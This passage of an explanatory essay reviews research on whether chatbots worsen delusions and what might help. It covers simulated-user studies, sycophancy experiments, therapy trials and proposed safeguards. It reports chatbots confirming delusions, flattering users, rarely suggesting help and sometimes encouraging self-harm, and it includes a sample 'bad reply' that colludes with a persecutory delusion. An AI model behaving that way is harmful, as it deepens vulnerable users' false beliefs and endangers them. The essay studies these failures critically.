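Adding 350 earlier messages raised GPT-5.4's rate of failing to discourage self-harm from 30.0% to 41.1%, whereas GPT-5.2 became safer as Lee's conversation went on. The difference could come from the models or from the conversations. Lee's was written to escalate and was full of warning signs by the end, while hundreds of messages from a real person may include plenty of ordinary talk that makes the alarming message stand out less. If so, the effect of a long conversation on a given model depends on what the conversation contains, and tests with a single invented patient could make a model look safer or less safe than it is.

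### Simulated users who answer back

Unlike a real user, a replayed transcript can't react to what the chatbot writes. In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) had a language model play 30 invented people in 4,200 conversations of 16 turns. Each person had two equally distressed versions, only one of them deluded, and both eventually talked of harming themselves or others. The deluded version might, for example, believe that self-harm had a spiritual purpose. Comparing the two versions shows the effect of the delusion itself.

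In replies to deluded users, GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the delusion less than 5% of the time, while the four open-weight models did so 41% to 61% of the time. Once users talked of harm, the small model OLMo-3-7B suggested professional or other support in 37.2% of its replies to undeluded users but only 8.3% of its replies to deluded ones. When asked to rate users' distress, models gave similar ratings whether or not the user was deluded, so a failure to detect distress does not explain the gap. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, by contrast, offered help more often when the user was deluded.

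Models were less likely to suggest help after a run of replies that accepted the user's premises, but only if she was deluded. A run of comforting replies had the same effect whether or not she was deluded, so comforting her did not distinguish the failures. This is some support for the idea that a chatbot's own earlier concessions keep it from changing course, though the correlation (−0.44) could also arise because weak models both accept premises and fail to suggest help.

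Claude Haiku's score was worse on the real transcripts, where it endorsed delusions in 11.9% of replies. The scoring methods differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But in the real transcripts another chatbot had often already agreed with the user, so Claude had to contradict what looked like its own earlier replies.

Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026) tested in *AI Psychosis* whether talking with a chatbot makes a simulated user sound more deluded. They based the simulated users on 1,166 people who had posted at least 100 times in Reddit forums about experiences such as paranoia, hearing voices and feeling unreal, and on others who posted about subjects like cooking and physics. GPT-5-nano read five posts by each person, then imitated that person in a 34-turn conversation with GPT-5 or one of two smaller models. The revised study contains 3,500 conversations. The program DelusionScore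 rated each message from 0 to 1.

With GPT-5, the score rose by 0.021 per turn in the first group and fell by 0.013 in the second. The averages were 0.75 and 0.37, a gap of about two standard deviations. A gap was expected, because the researchers had trained DelusionScore to tell posts in the first set of forums from posts in the second, and the simulated users were imitating people from the same forums. A high score can also mean that someone is describing a feeling of unreality, which people often do while knowing that the world is real.

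The rise over time is more interesting, but it depended on comparing users who otherwise wrote in similar ways. Without this matching, the first group's score stayed flat with GPT-5 (−0.001 per turn), perhaps partly because it was already high.

The best evidence in the study that the chatbot matters is that scores fell instead of rising when the researchers told it the user's latest score before each reply. In a paraphrased example, a user daydreams about running a café and then writes that it feels remembered, not imagined. The ordinary chatbot agrees that "it truly sounds like memory rather than fantasy". The chatbot given the score explains that familiar thoughts can start to feel like memories. The first reply encourages the confusion that reality monitoring is supposed to prevent. But GPT-5-nano played the user, so the example doesn't show a person mistaking a daydream for a memory.

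### The chatbot in the test and the chatbot on the phone

Researchers mostly access models through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send text to another. Ordinary users type into an app, where the company may add instructions, filters and memory. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Peter Kirgis and colleagues at Princeton tested whether this difference matters. The model Kimi K2 generated a user's messages in 14 scenarios, such as a vaccine conspiracy or a delusion of grandeur. Research assistants pasted these messages by hand into ChatGPT's website, and the team ran the same scenarios through the API. Testing GPT-4o and GPT-5 both ways produced 56 conversations of 20 turns each.

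GPT-4o behaved almost twice as badly through the API as on the website, where it suggested outside help 40 times as often. GPT-5 behaved somewhat worse on the website. API tests can therefore overstate or understate how dangerous a chatbot is on the website. There, GPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behaviour as GPT-5. GPT-4o also suggested help mostly near the start of a conversation, while GPT-5 did so increasingly often as the user got worse. Still, GPT-5 flattered the user nearly once per turn and seldom pushed back. In one conversation, the simulated user kept typing while claiming to be in an ambulance and then in hospital, and GPT-5 cheerfully accepted this.

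A model can also change while keeping its name. In August 2025, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour through the API, but in October it showed far more helpful than harmful behaviour in the same scenarios. The newest models in these experiments date from spring 2026, so even the good results for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 are weak evidence about the chatbots people are using in December 2026.

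The scores are only moderately reliable. In the Princeton study, two human graders agreed with each other less than each agreed with GPT-5. This may mean that GPT-5 is a consistent grader, or that "escalation" and "sycophancy" are hard to recognise. Small differences between models therefore mean little, but disagreement among graders could hardly explain the gap between GPT-5.4's 1.2% and Grok's 62.3%.

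### What an agreeable chatbot does to volunteers

The largest published experiments on people concern quarrels rather than delusions. For *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum users had voted that every one of these posters was in the wrong, but eleven chatbots took the poster's side in 51% of cases on average.

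The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, people imagined being at fault in such a conflict and read a single reply that either took their side or did not. In the third, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives in an eight-turn chat.

| Experiment | People | Exposure | Feeling "in the right" | Willingness to repair things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | One reply | +2.07 points (62%) | −1.34 points (28%) |
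| Imagined conflict, "human" or "AI" reply | 801 | One reply | +1.55 points (43%) | −1.04 points (21%) |
| Own conflict | 800 | Eight turns | +1.03 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

These are differences between people who got a sycophantic reply and people who got one that did not take their side. No group went without a reply, so we can't tell how much of each difference came from flattery raising people's conviction and how much from criticism lowering it. The smaller effects in the third experiment are also more realistic. People know a lot about their own quarrels, and a chatbot that has heard only one side may be less able to change their minds.

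A warm, human-sounding reply was not significantly more persuasive than a neutral one with the same content, and it made no significant difference whether people thought a person or an AI had written it. Morrin and colleagues suspect that people give a chatbot's testimony more weight when its tone is warm. This result doesn't support that idea, but it comes from single replies, and weeks of warmth might work differently. Thinking that the adviser was objective did strengthen the effect. Someone who mistakes a flatterer for a neutral judge is like the naive user in Chandra and colleagues' model.

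*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people, covering four political topics and four language models. Agreeable chatbots made people too confident and their attitudes more extreme. They also led people to rate themselves more favourably, according to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*. People preferred the agreeable chatbots and tended not to notice the sycophancy.

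This does not happen with every kind of question. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) studied 1,500 people making decisions in 30 settings. The AI's advice was sycophantic, yet people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together. For example, if one person is inclined to take a risky job and another to refuse it, a chatbot may encourage both but still mention the risk to the first and the salary to the second. Conlon and Schwardmann think that people use this information and allow for a typical amount of flattery, though an unusually flattering answer still sways them. Chandra and colleagues' informed user behaves in roughly the same way. Political attitudes may be different because people have often heard the main arguments before, so the chatbot adds only its agreement.

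### From firmer opinions to delusions

None of these volunteers became deluded, and nobody should have expected them to. Bergson and colleagues linked psychosis to chatbot use in about 1 in 7,700 mental health patients over more than three years. At that rate, an experiment with 800 such patients would see:

800 ÷ 7,700 ≈ 0.1 cases

Even that would take years, not eight turns. An average can also hide the people who matter most. A one-point rise could mean that everybody became slightly surer they were right, or that most people didn't change and a few became impossible to persuade.

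It is also unclear how to extrapolate from minutes of conversation to months. The effects might accumulate over many conversations, or people might get used to the praise and stop believing it. Brooks talked to ChatGPT for about 300 hours, and we can't tell from a short experiment which of these would have happened to most people in his place.

Researchers can make simulated users as deluded as they like within an afternoon, but these users, like the simulated worker in Dohnány and colleagues' study, reveal little about people. Tests of chatbots are therefore most informative about what the chatbot says. They show that some companies have built chatbots that rarely endorse delusions, but they can't show how many delusions this will prevent.

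Researchers have mainly measured the second of the three parts of epistemic instability, which is having more confidence than the evidence supports. The clearest case is Batista and Griffiths's number puzzle, because it had a right answer, though the unmodified chatbot raised confidence only slightly (by 0.24 standard deviations). Cheng and colleagues could compare people's judgement only with a vote by strangers, and only in the imagined conflicts. Political opinions can also become firmer without becoming worse.

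None of these experiments on people measured the first part, misjudging where an idea came from, as a main outcome. Researchers could test for it without much difficulty by asking volunteers a week later which of their arguments they had thought of themselves, which they had read in a document and which the chatbot had supplied. Ruth would have named the wrong source for the "second ledger".

The evidence for the third part, the weakening of people's checks on their own thinking, is indirect. The longest experiment lasted three weeks and was one of five studies, with 3,075 people in total, that Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues report in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. People who used sycophantic chatbots came to find dealing with other people harder and less rewarding. This may well lead them to stop testing their ideas on friends, but the researchers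 were studying close relationships, and someone can find a friend tiring and still ask her whether a theory makes sense.

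## What helps people test their beliefs again?

Suppose Irene tells her sister that coughing strangers are signalling to one another, and her sister says this is nonsense. Her sister is right, but this gives Irene little reason to change her mind. If there were no plot, her sister would deny it perhaps 95% of the time. If there were one, she might still deny it 90% of the time, because she would either know nothing about it or be part of it. The denial should therefore divide Irene's odds that the plot exists by only 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06. Irene may also stop confiding in her sister.

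Agreeing with Irene would be worse. Clinicians call going along with a delusion "collusion", and they try to avoid it without arguing. They acknowledge the distress without endorsing the belief, and return to something the person can check. *AI psychosis is not a new threat* recommends a similar approach for chatbots, which should also encourage users to seek help from other people.

Imagine that Irene types this to a chatbot at two in the morning: "The people coughing outside my flat are signalling to each other about me. I've hardly slept since Sunday."

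A bad reply would be: "You're very perceptive. A cough is an ideal signal because nobody else would suspect it. Note the time of each one and we can work out the code."

A good reply would be: "That sounds frightening, and so little sleep must make it worse. I can't tell why people are coughing, but the coughing alone doesn't show that it's about you. Is there someone you trust who could be with you tonight? If you feel in danger or still can't sleep, please contact a doctor or an emergency service. After some rest, we could work out what you'd expect to notice if they just had colds."

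The bad reply adds a code to the plot and gives Irene a reason to stay awake listening for it. The good reply takes her fear seriously, admits what the chatbot doesn't know, and doesn't insist that she is wrong. In *Helping Patients With Persecutory Delusions Find Safety*, Freeman (2026) advises therapists to stay open to the possibility that a patient's fear is partly or completely correct. David's wife really was having an affair, so a therapist who set out to prove him wrong would have failed.

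Freeman thinks therapists can weaken a delusion without disputing it, by helping the patient build a competing belief about safety. A therapist might tell Irene that her fear makes sense given how the coughs feel to her, but that it is exhausting her and keeping her indoors. The therapist might then suggest that perhaps it is now safe enough to visit the corner shop in the daytime, so she could do her own shopping again. Irene can test this without first giving up her belief in the plot. She predicts what will happen, goes to the shop, and compares the result with her prediction.

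This fails if she has what Freeman calls a "blocking belief", which explains away the absence of harm. For example, she may think the plotters are "playing a long game" and letting her feel safe before they attack. She would then learn as little from a quiet walk down the main street as from one through the back streets. Freeman recommends discussing such beliefs openly, along with the advantages and disadvantages of acting on them.

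The advice against confrontation is based more on clinical experience than on experiments that compare gentle and blunt replies. Contradiction sometimes works, too. Allan Brooks gave up his mathematical theory after Gemini told him it was almost certainly false.

### What the therapy trials found

In cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) for psychosis, a therapist and a patient examine how the patient interprets events and what else could explain them. Freeman, Emsley and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of a theoretically driven cognitive therapy (the Feeling Safe Programme)*, put the average effect of CBT on delusions at about 0.3 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, about 62% of treated patients would do better than the average patient without the therapy.

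Freeman and colleagues found only two earlier trials that compared this therapy with befriending, in which the therapist mostly chats about everyday subjects. Neither found a difference in symptoms at the end of treatment, though one favoured CBT nine months later. So patients can improve about as much without examining their beliefs, at least at first. This makes it doubtful that learning to reason differently explains most of the early gain, but the average effect doesn't show whether patients' belief flexibility improved.

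Metacognitive training teaches patients about common errors in thinking, such as deciding too quickly or being too sure of a wrong answer. It aims to "plant the seeds of doubt", according to *Baseline cognitive insight moderates the efficacy of metacognitive training for psychosis*. *Metacognition and Self-Disturbances in Schizophrenia* explains that the trainer discusses these errors in general instead of attacking the delusion, so patients may resist less.

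Metacognitive training for psychosis seems to help. *Immediate and Sustained Outcomes and Moderators Associated With Metacognitive Training for Psychosis* (Penney, Sauvé and colleagues, 2022) combined 40 reports on 1,816 people and found that the training reduced delusions. *Metacognitive training for psychosis (MCT)*, a review of meta-analyses, reports an effect of 0.47 standard deviations on delusions, hallucinations and similar symptoms.

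Some evidence suggests that the training also makes patients more flexible. *Evidence-based psychosocial interventions in schizophrenia* describes a meta-analysis in which patients became more willing to reflect on their own judgement, and this lasted until follow-up. They were also less certain of their judgement, but only immediately after treatment. It is unclear whether changes in reasoning explain the improvement in symptoms. Samson and colleagues report that the training reduced reasoning biases only slightly, and that the effect disappeared when researchers included follow-up data or considered only high-quality studies.

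SlowMo targets flexibility more directly. Its designers distinguish fast, intuitive thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. Ward and Garety (2019), in *Fast and slow thinking in distressing delusions*, suggest that people with distressing delusions rely too much on fast thinking and too seldom override it with slow thinking. Overriding fast thinking takes effort because the person has to set a belief aside briefly while imagining that something else is true.

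Garety, Ward and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of SlowMo, a Blended Digital Therapy Targeting Reasoning, on Paranoia*, tested the therapy on 361 people with psychosis and persistent paranoia. Half received only their usual care. The other half also had eight sessions with a therapist and a phone app that showed their safer thoughts in bubbles when they needed them. The trial's main outcome was paranoia at 24 weeks, which had fallen by 0.20 standard deviations more in the SlowMo group. This difference was not statistically significant, so strictly speaking the trial failed. But the difference at 12 weeks was significant (0.30), and interviewers found that conviction in the delusions had fallen more in the SlowMo group at both points.

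The Feeling Safe programme tries to reduce whatever keeps a persecutory delusion going, such as worry, poor sleep or low self-confidence, and then helps patients discover that they are safe. Freeman and colleagues randomly assigned 130 patients, all at least 60% sure of their delusion, to this programme or to befriending by the same therapists. Over six months, average conviction fell from 87% to 49% in the Feeling Safe group and from 86% to 60% in the befriending group. Conviction dropped below 50% in 51% of the Feeling Safe patients and 35% of the befriending patients, but that difference was not statistically significant.

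Both trials asked patients how likely it was that they were mistaken about their delusion.

| Group | Before treatment | End of treatment |
|---|---|---|
| SlowMo | 35% | 49% |
| Usual care | 35% | 40% |
| Feeling Safe | 19% | 48% |
| Befriending | 20% | 37% |

Flexibility improved more with each therapy than in its comparison group. In the SlowMo trial, it accounted for about 40% of the effect on paranoia at 12 weeks and 56% at 24 weeks. Reduced worry accounted for about as much, though the therapy didn't target worry. SlowMo patients were not significantly better than the usual-care group at thinking of alternative explanations. Hasty decisions on the beads task became less common in both groups, with no significant difference between them.

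In the Feeling Safe trial, flexibility accounted for 94% of the programme's effect on how firmly patients held their delusions. Only one of the 64 patients completed the module on reasoning, so the programme probably didn't work by teaching people to reason better. Feeling less vulnerable accounted for 98% of the effect, so patients may have become more open to doubt because they were less afraid. These percentages are weak evidence about causes, because a patient who becomes less sure of a delusion will almost automatically say that she is more likely to be mistaken, and the researchers asked both questions at the same assessment.

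Freeman and colleagues describe the effect on conviction as large, at 0.86 standard deviations. They divided the adjusted difference between the groups, 10.7 points, by the standard deviation at the start, about 12.4 points. Scores varied little at that stage because only people who were fairly sure of their delusion could join. By the end, the standard deviation was about 32 points, which would make the effect only 0.34. The 10.7-point difference is easier to interpret than either figure. It was no longer significant at 12 months.

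Befriending was also followed by a large fall, of 26 points. Patients who join a trial when they are most convinced might become less so anyway, and there was no untreated group to compare them with. Still, regular friendly company may be part of what helps. If so, a chatbot that replaces a person's friends could do harm even if it never agrees with a delusion.

### Can a chatbot supply counterevidence?

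Chatbots can change some false beliefs. In September 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in *Science* an experiment with 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each person described the theory and the evidence for it, then had a three-round conversation with GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to argue against the theory, and it could respond to each person's own reasons. Belief fell by about 20% on average, equivalent to a drop from 80 to 64 on a 100-point scale. The effect lasted at least two months.

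Later experiments helped explain this result. In 2025, Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that the chatbot had little effect when it had to argue without facts and evidence. The same year, Esther Boissin and colleagues reported that the conversations worked about as well when people thought they were talking to a human expert. The facts therefore seem to have mattered more than any special trust in a machine.

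But the same method can also spread conspiracy theories. In an experiment that Costello and other colleagues released in January 2026, GPT-4o argued either for or against theories that people were unsure about, and it was about as good at raising belief as at lowering it. An ordinary chatbot isn't instructed to debunk theories, so a user who asks it to develop one may get arguments for it instead of the counterarguments that volunteers in the first experiment got.

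Such conversations may not work on delusions. The volunteers were presumably calm enough to complete a survey, and they had agreed to discuss their beliefs. Many of their theories were about public events, which a language model's training data covers extensively. A chatbot can explain why a burning skyscraper might collapse, but it has no facts about the people coughing outside Irene's flat. It could only argue that a plot is unlikely in general, which she probably already knows.

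Repeated experiences may also reinforce a delusion. Each new cough feels significant to Irene, whereas a man who doubts the moon landings doesn't keep having experiences that seem to confirm his doubt. A 20% fall in her belief might therefore not last. She might also come to suspect that the chatbot was part of the plot, especially if it argued well.

But Carolina Flores's examples show that some deluded people respond to evidence, and people like Brooks may resemble Costello's volunteers more than they resemble Irene. Brooks's theory made claims about mathematics and encryption that others could check. Factual conversations seem most promising for beliefs like his, particularly in the first few weeks, though this is a guess. Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, caution that measuring drift in someone's beliefs differs from measuring a change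 of opinion on a controversial political statement.

### Instructions written while well

Morrin and colleagues propose that patients write a "digital safety plan" with a clinician while well, to prepare for a relapse. Sapatkin (2025), in *How popular AIs may be fueling psychosis*, describes its central part, a "personalised instruction protocol" that the patient gives to the chatbot. It could list the themes of past delusions and the early signs of illness, and give the chatbot permission to intervene gently if they return. The patient could also write a message for the chatbot to show if the patient seems unsure what is real.

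Ms. A, who came to believe that she could contact her dead brother, might have written such a plan after her first stay in hospital. It could have had the chatbot ask how she had slept whenever she mentioned reaching him, then show her a note she had written about what happened last time. She might have trusted this note more than a company's warning. But during her second delusion she also believed that ChatGPT was taking over her phone, and by then she might have thought it had forged the note.

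Morrin and colleagues also propose reflective check-ins, in which the chatbot pauses the conversation and asks the user to think about it. A check-in is useful only if the answer could change what happens next. When Brooks asked ChatGPT for reality checks, it only reassured him further. Questions about when he had last slept, or which mathematician had read his work, would have been harder for the chatbot to answer for him.

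Digital advance statements extend an existing practice in which patients record how they would like others to treat them if they become ill again. A patient could, for example, ask a chatbot to stop discussing a certain subject. During a relapse, though, she may delete the statement or open a different app. A statement she couldn't delete would be more effective, but somebody else would have to decide when she was well enough to change it.

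Finally, escalation protocols would specify when a chatbot should direct someone to human help. They are the most urgent of the four proposals, since chatbots in the logs that Jared Moore and colleagues analysed sometimes encouraged self-harm or violence. They require the company to recognise a crisis from text. Moore and colleagues recommend filters that flag dangerous conversations, but Stanford HAI's *AI’s ‘Delusional Spirals’ (and What to Do About Them)* (2026) reports their concern that privacy could be an obstacle. If a chatbot uses such filters, a person who fears surveillance may be right to think that it is monitoring her.

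Morrin and colleagues based these proposals on a narrative review of about 15 cases and on existing ways of preventing relapse. They did not test whether any of the proposals reduces delusions. The instruction protocols and advance statements would not help people like Brooks, who had no known history of mental illness and no reason to write either.

### Training, time limits and warnings

Companies can protect people without a diagnosis by making chatbots less sycophantic. This remedy has the best evidence, at least for its effect on the chatbot. In *DelusionEval*'s replayed conversations, GPT-5.4 endorsed delusions far less often than GPT-4o. We can't tell how much of that improvement came from reducing sycophancy, or how many delusions it has prevented. In Shimgekar and colleagues' simulations, telling the chatbot how deluded a user sounded also improved its later conversations.

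Companies also have a reason not to make chatbots much less agreeable, because volunteers tend to prefer agreeable ones. Moore and colleagues want developers to test whether a model encourages delusional spirals, which would at least reveal the harm from agreeableness before release.

Limits on long sessions have less direct support. Microsoft temporarily capped the length of conversations with its Bing chatbot in 2023, after acknowledging that longer ones were more likely to stray from the intended tone. Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues note that OpenAI has also acknowledged that its safeguards are less reliable in long conversations. Hudon and Stip consider prolonged, night-time and solitary use to be risks that people can probably change. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* recommends combining limits on use with better sleep, less drug use and more human support. Shah and Morrin suggest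 that clinicians discuss restricting access with patients during an acute episode.

None of these papers tested a time limit. The sleep experiments indirectly support a limit that gets people to bed, but users might lie awake anyway or switch to another chatbot. Starting a new conversation can also help or harm. It probably helped Brooks that Gemini judged his theory without seeing the long conversation behind it. But Claude and GPT-5.2 gave the fictional Lee safer replies as his conversation got longer, and a time limit that erased the earlier messages would have removed the signs of how ill he was.

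Warnings are easy to add, but their usefulness depends on their content. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* proposes teaching patients that chatbots are sycophantic and that this can strengthen a delusion. In Chandra and colleagues' simulations, users who knew about sycophancy became certain of a falsehood far less often. A reminder that the chatbot is a machine doesn't give users this knowledge. "This chatbot may agree with you even if you are wrong" is more useful because it helps users judge how much weight to give the chatbot's agreement.

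Real users may still ignore the warning or assume that it applies to other people. Ms. A's chatbot told her that it could not replace her brother, but she kept trying. A warning probably works better before someone becomes attached to a belief, when they have less reason to explain the warning away.

### If the user leaves

A chatbot that challenges people can help only those who keep talking to it. Suppose that 100 people with fears like Irene's use a blunt chatbot, and 60 of them leave when it contradicts them. It persuades 30% of the rest to call someone they trust. A gentler chatbot loses only ten people but persuades 20% of those who stay:

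Blunt chatbot: 40 × 0.3 = 12 people

Gentler chatbot: 90 × 0.2 = 18 people

These invented numbers show how a safety test could favour the wrong chatbot. A test that scored only the replies, or only the people who stayed, would rank the blunt chatbot higher. Some of the 60 people who left it might then have found a chatbot that agreed with them.

Refusing to continue a conversation carries a similar risk. Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues compare an abrupt refusal to a psychotherapist walking out when a session becomes difficult. They note that patients who end therapy early tend to do worse, and that a sudden disconnection from a crisis line can interrupt recovery. The comparison with therapy is imperfect, since patients may leave early because they are doing badly. The researchers acknowledge that none of this proves any particular chatbot rule harmful, and they want supervised experiments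 on different ways of ending a conversation.

For Irene, a refusal could easily become part of the delusion. If the chatbot stopped replying as soon as she mentioned the signals, she might conclude that somebody had silenced it. It would do better to explain that it can't help her decode the coughs but can help her contact her sister or a doctor. Keeping her talking all night would also be a failure, even if the chatbot gently questioned the plot, because she would still be awake and alone.
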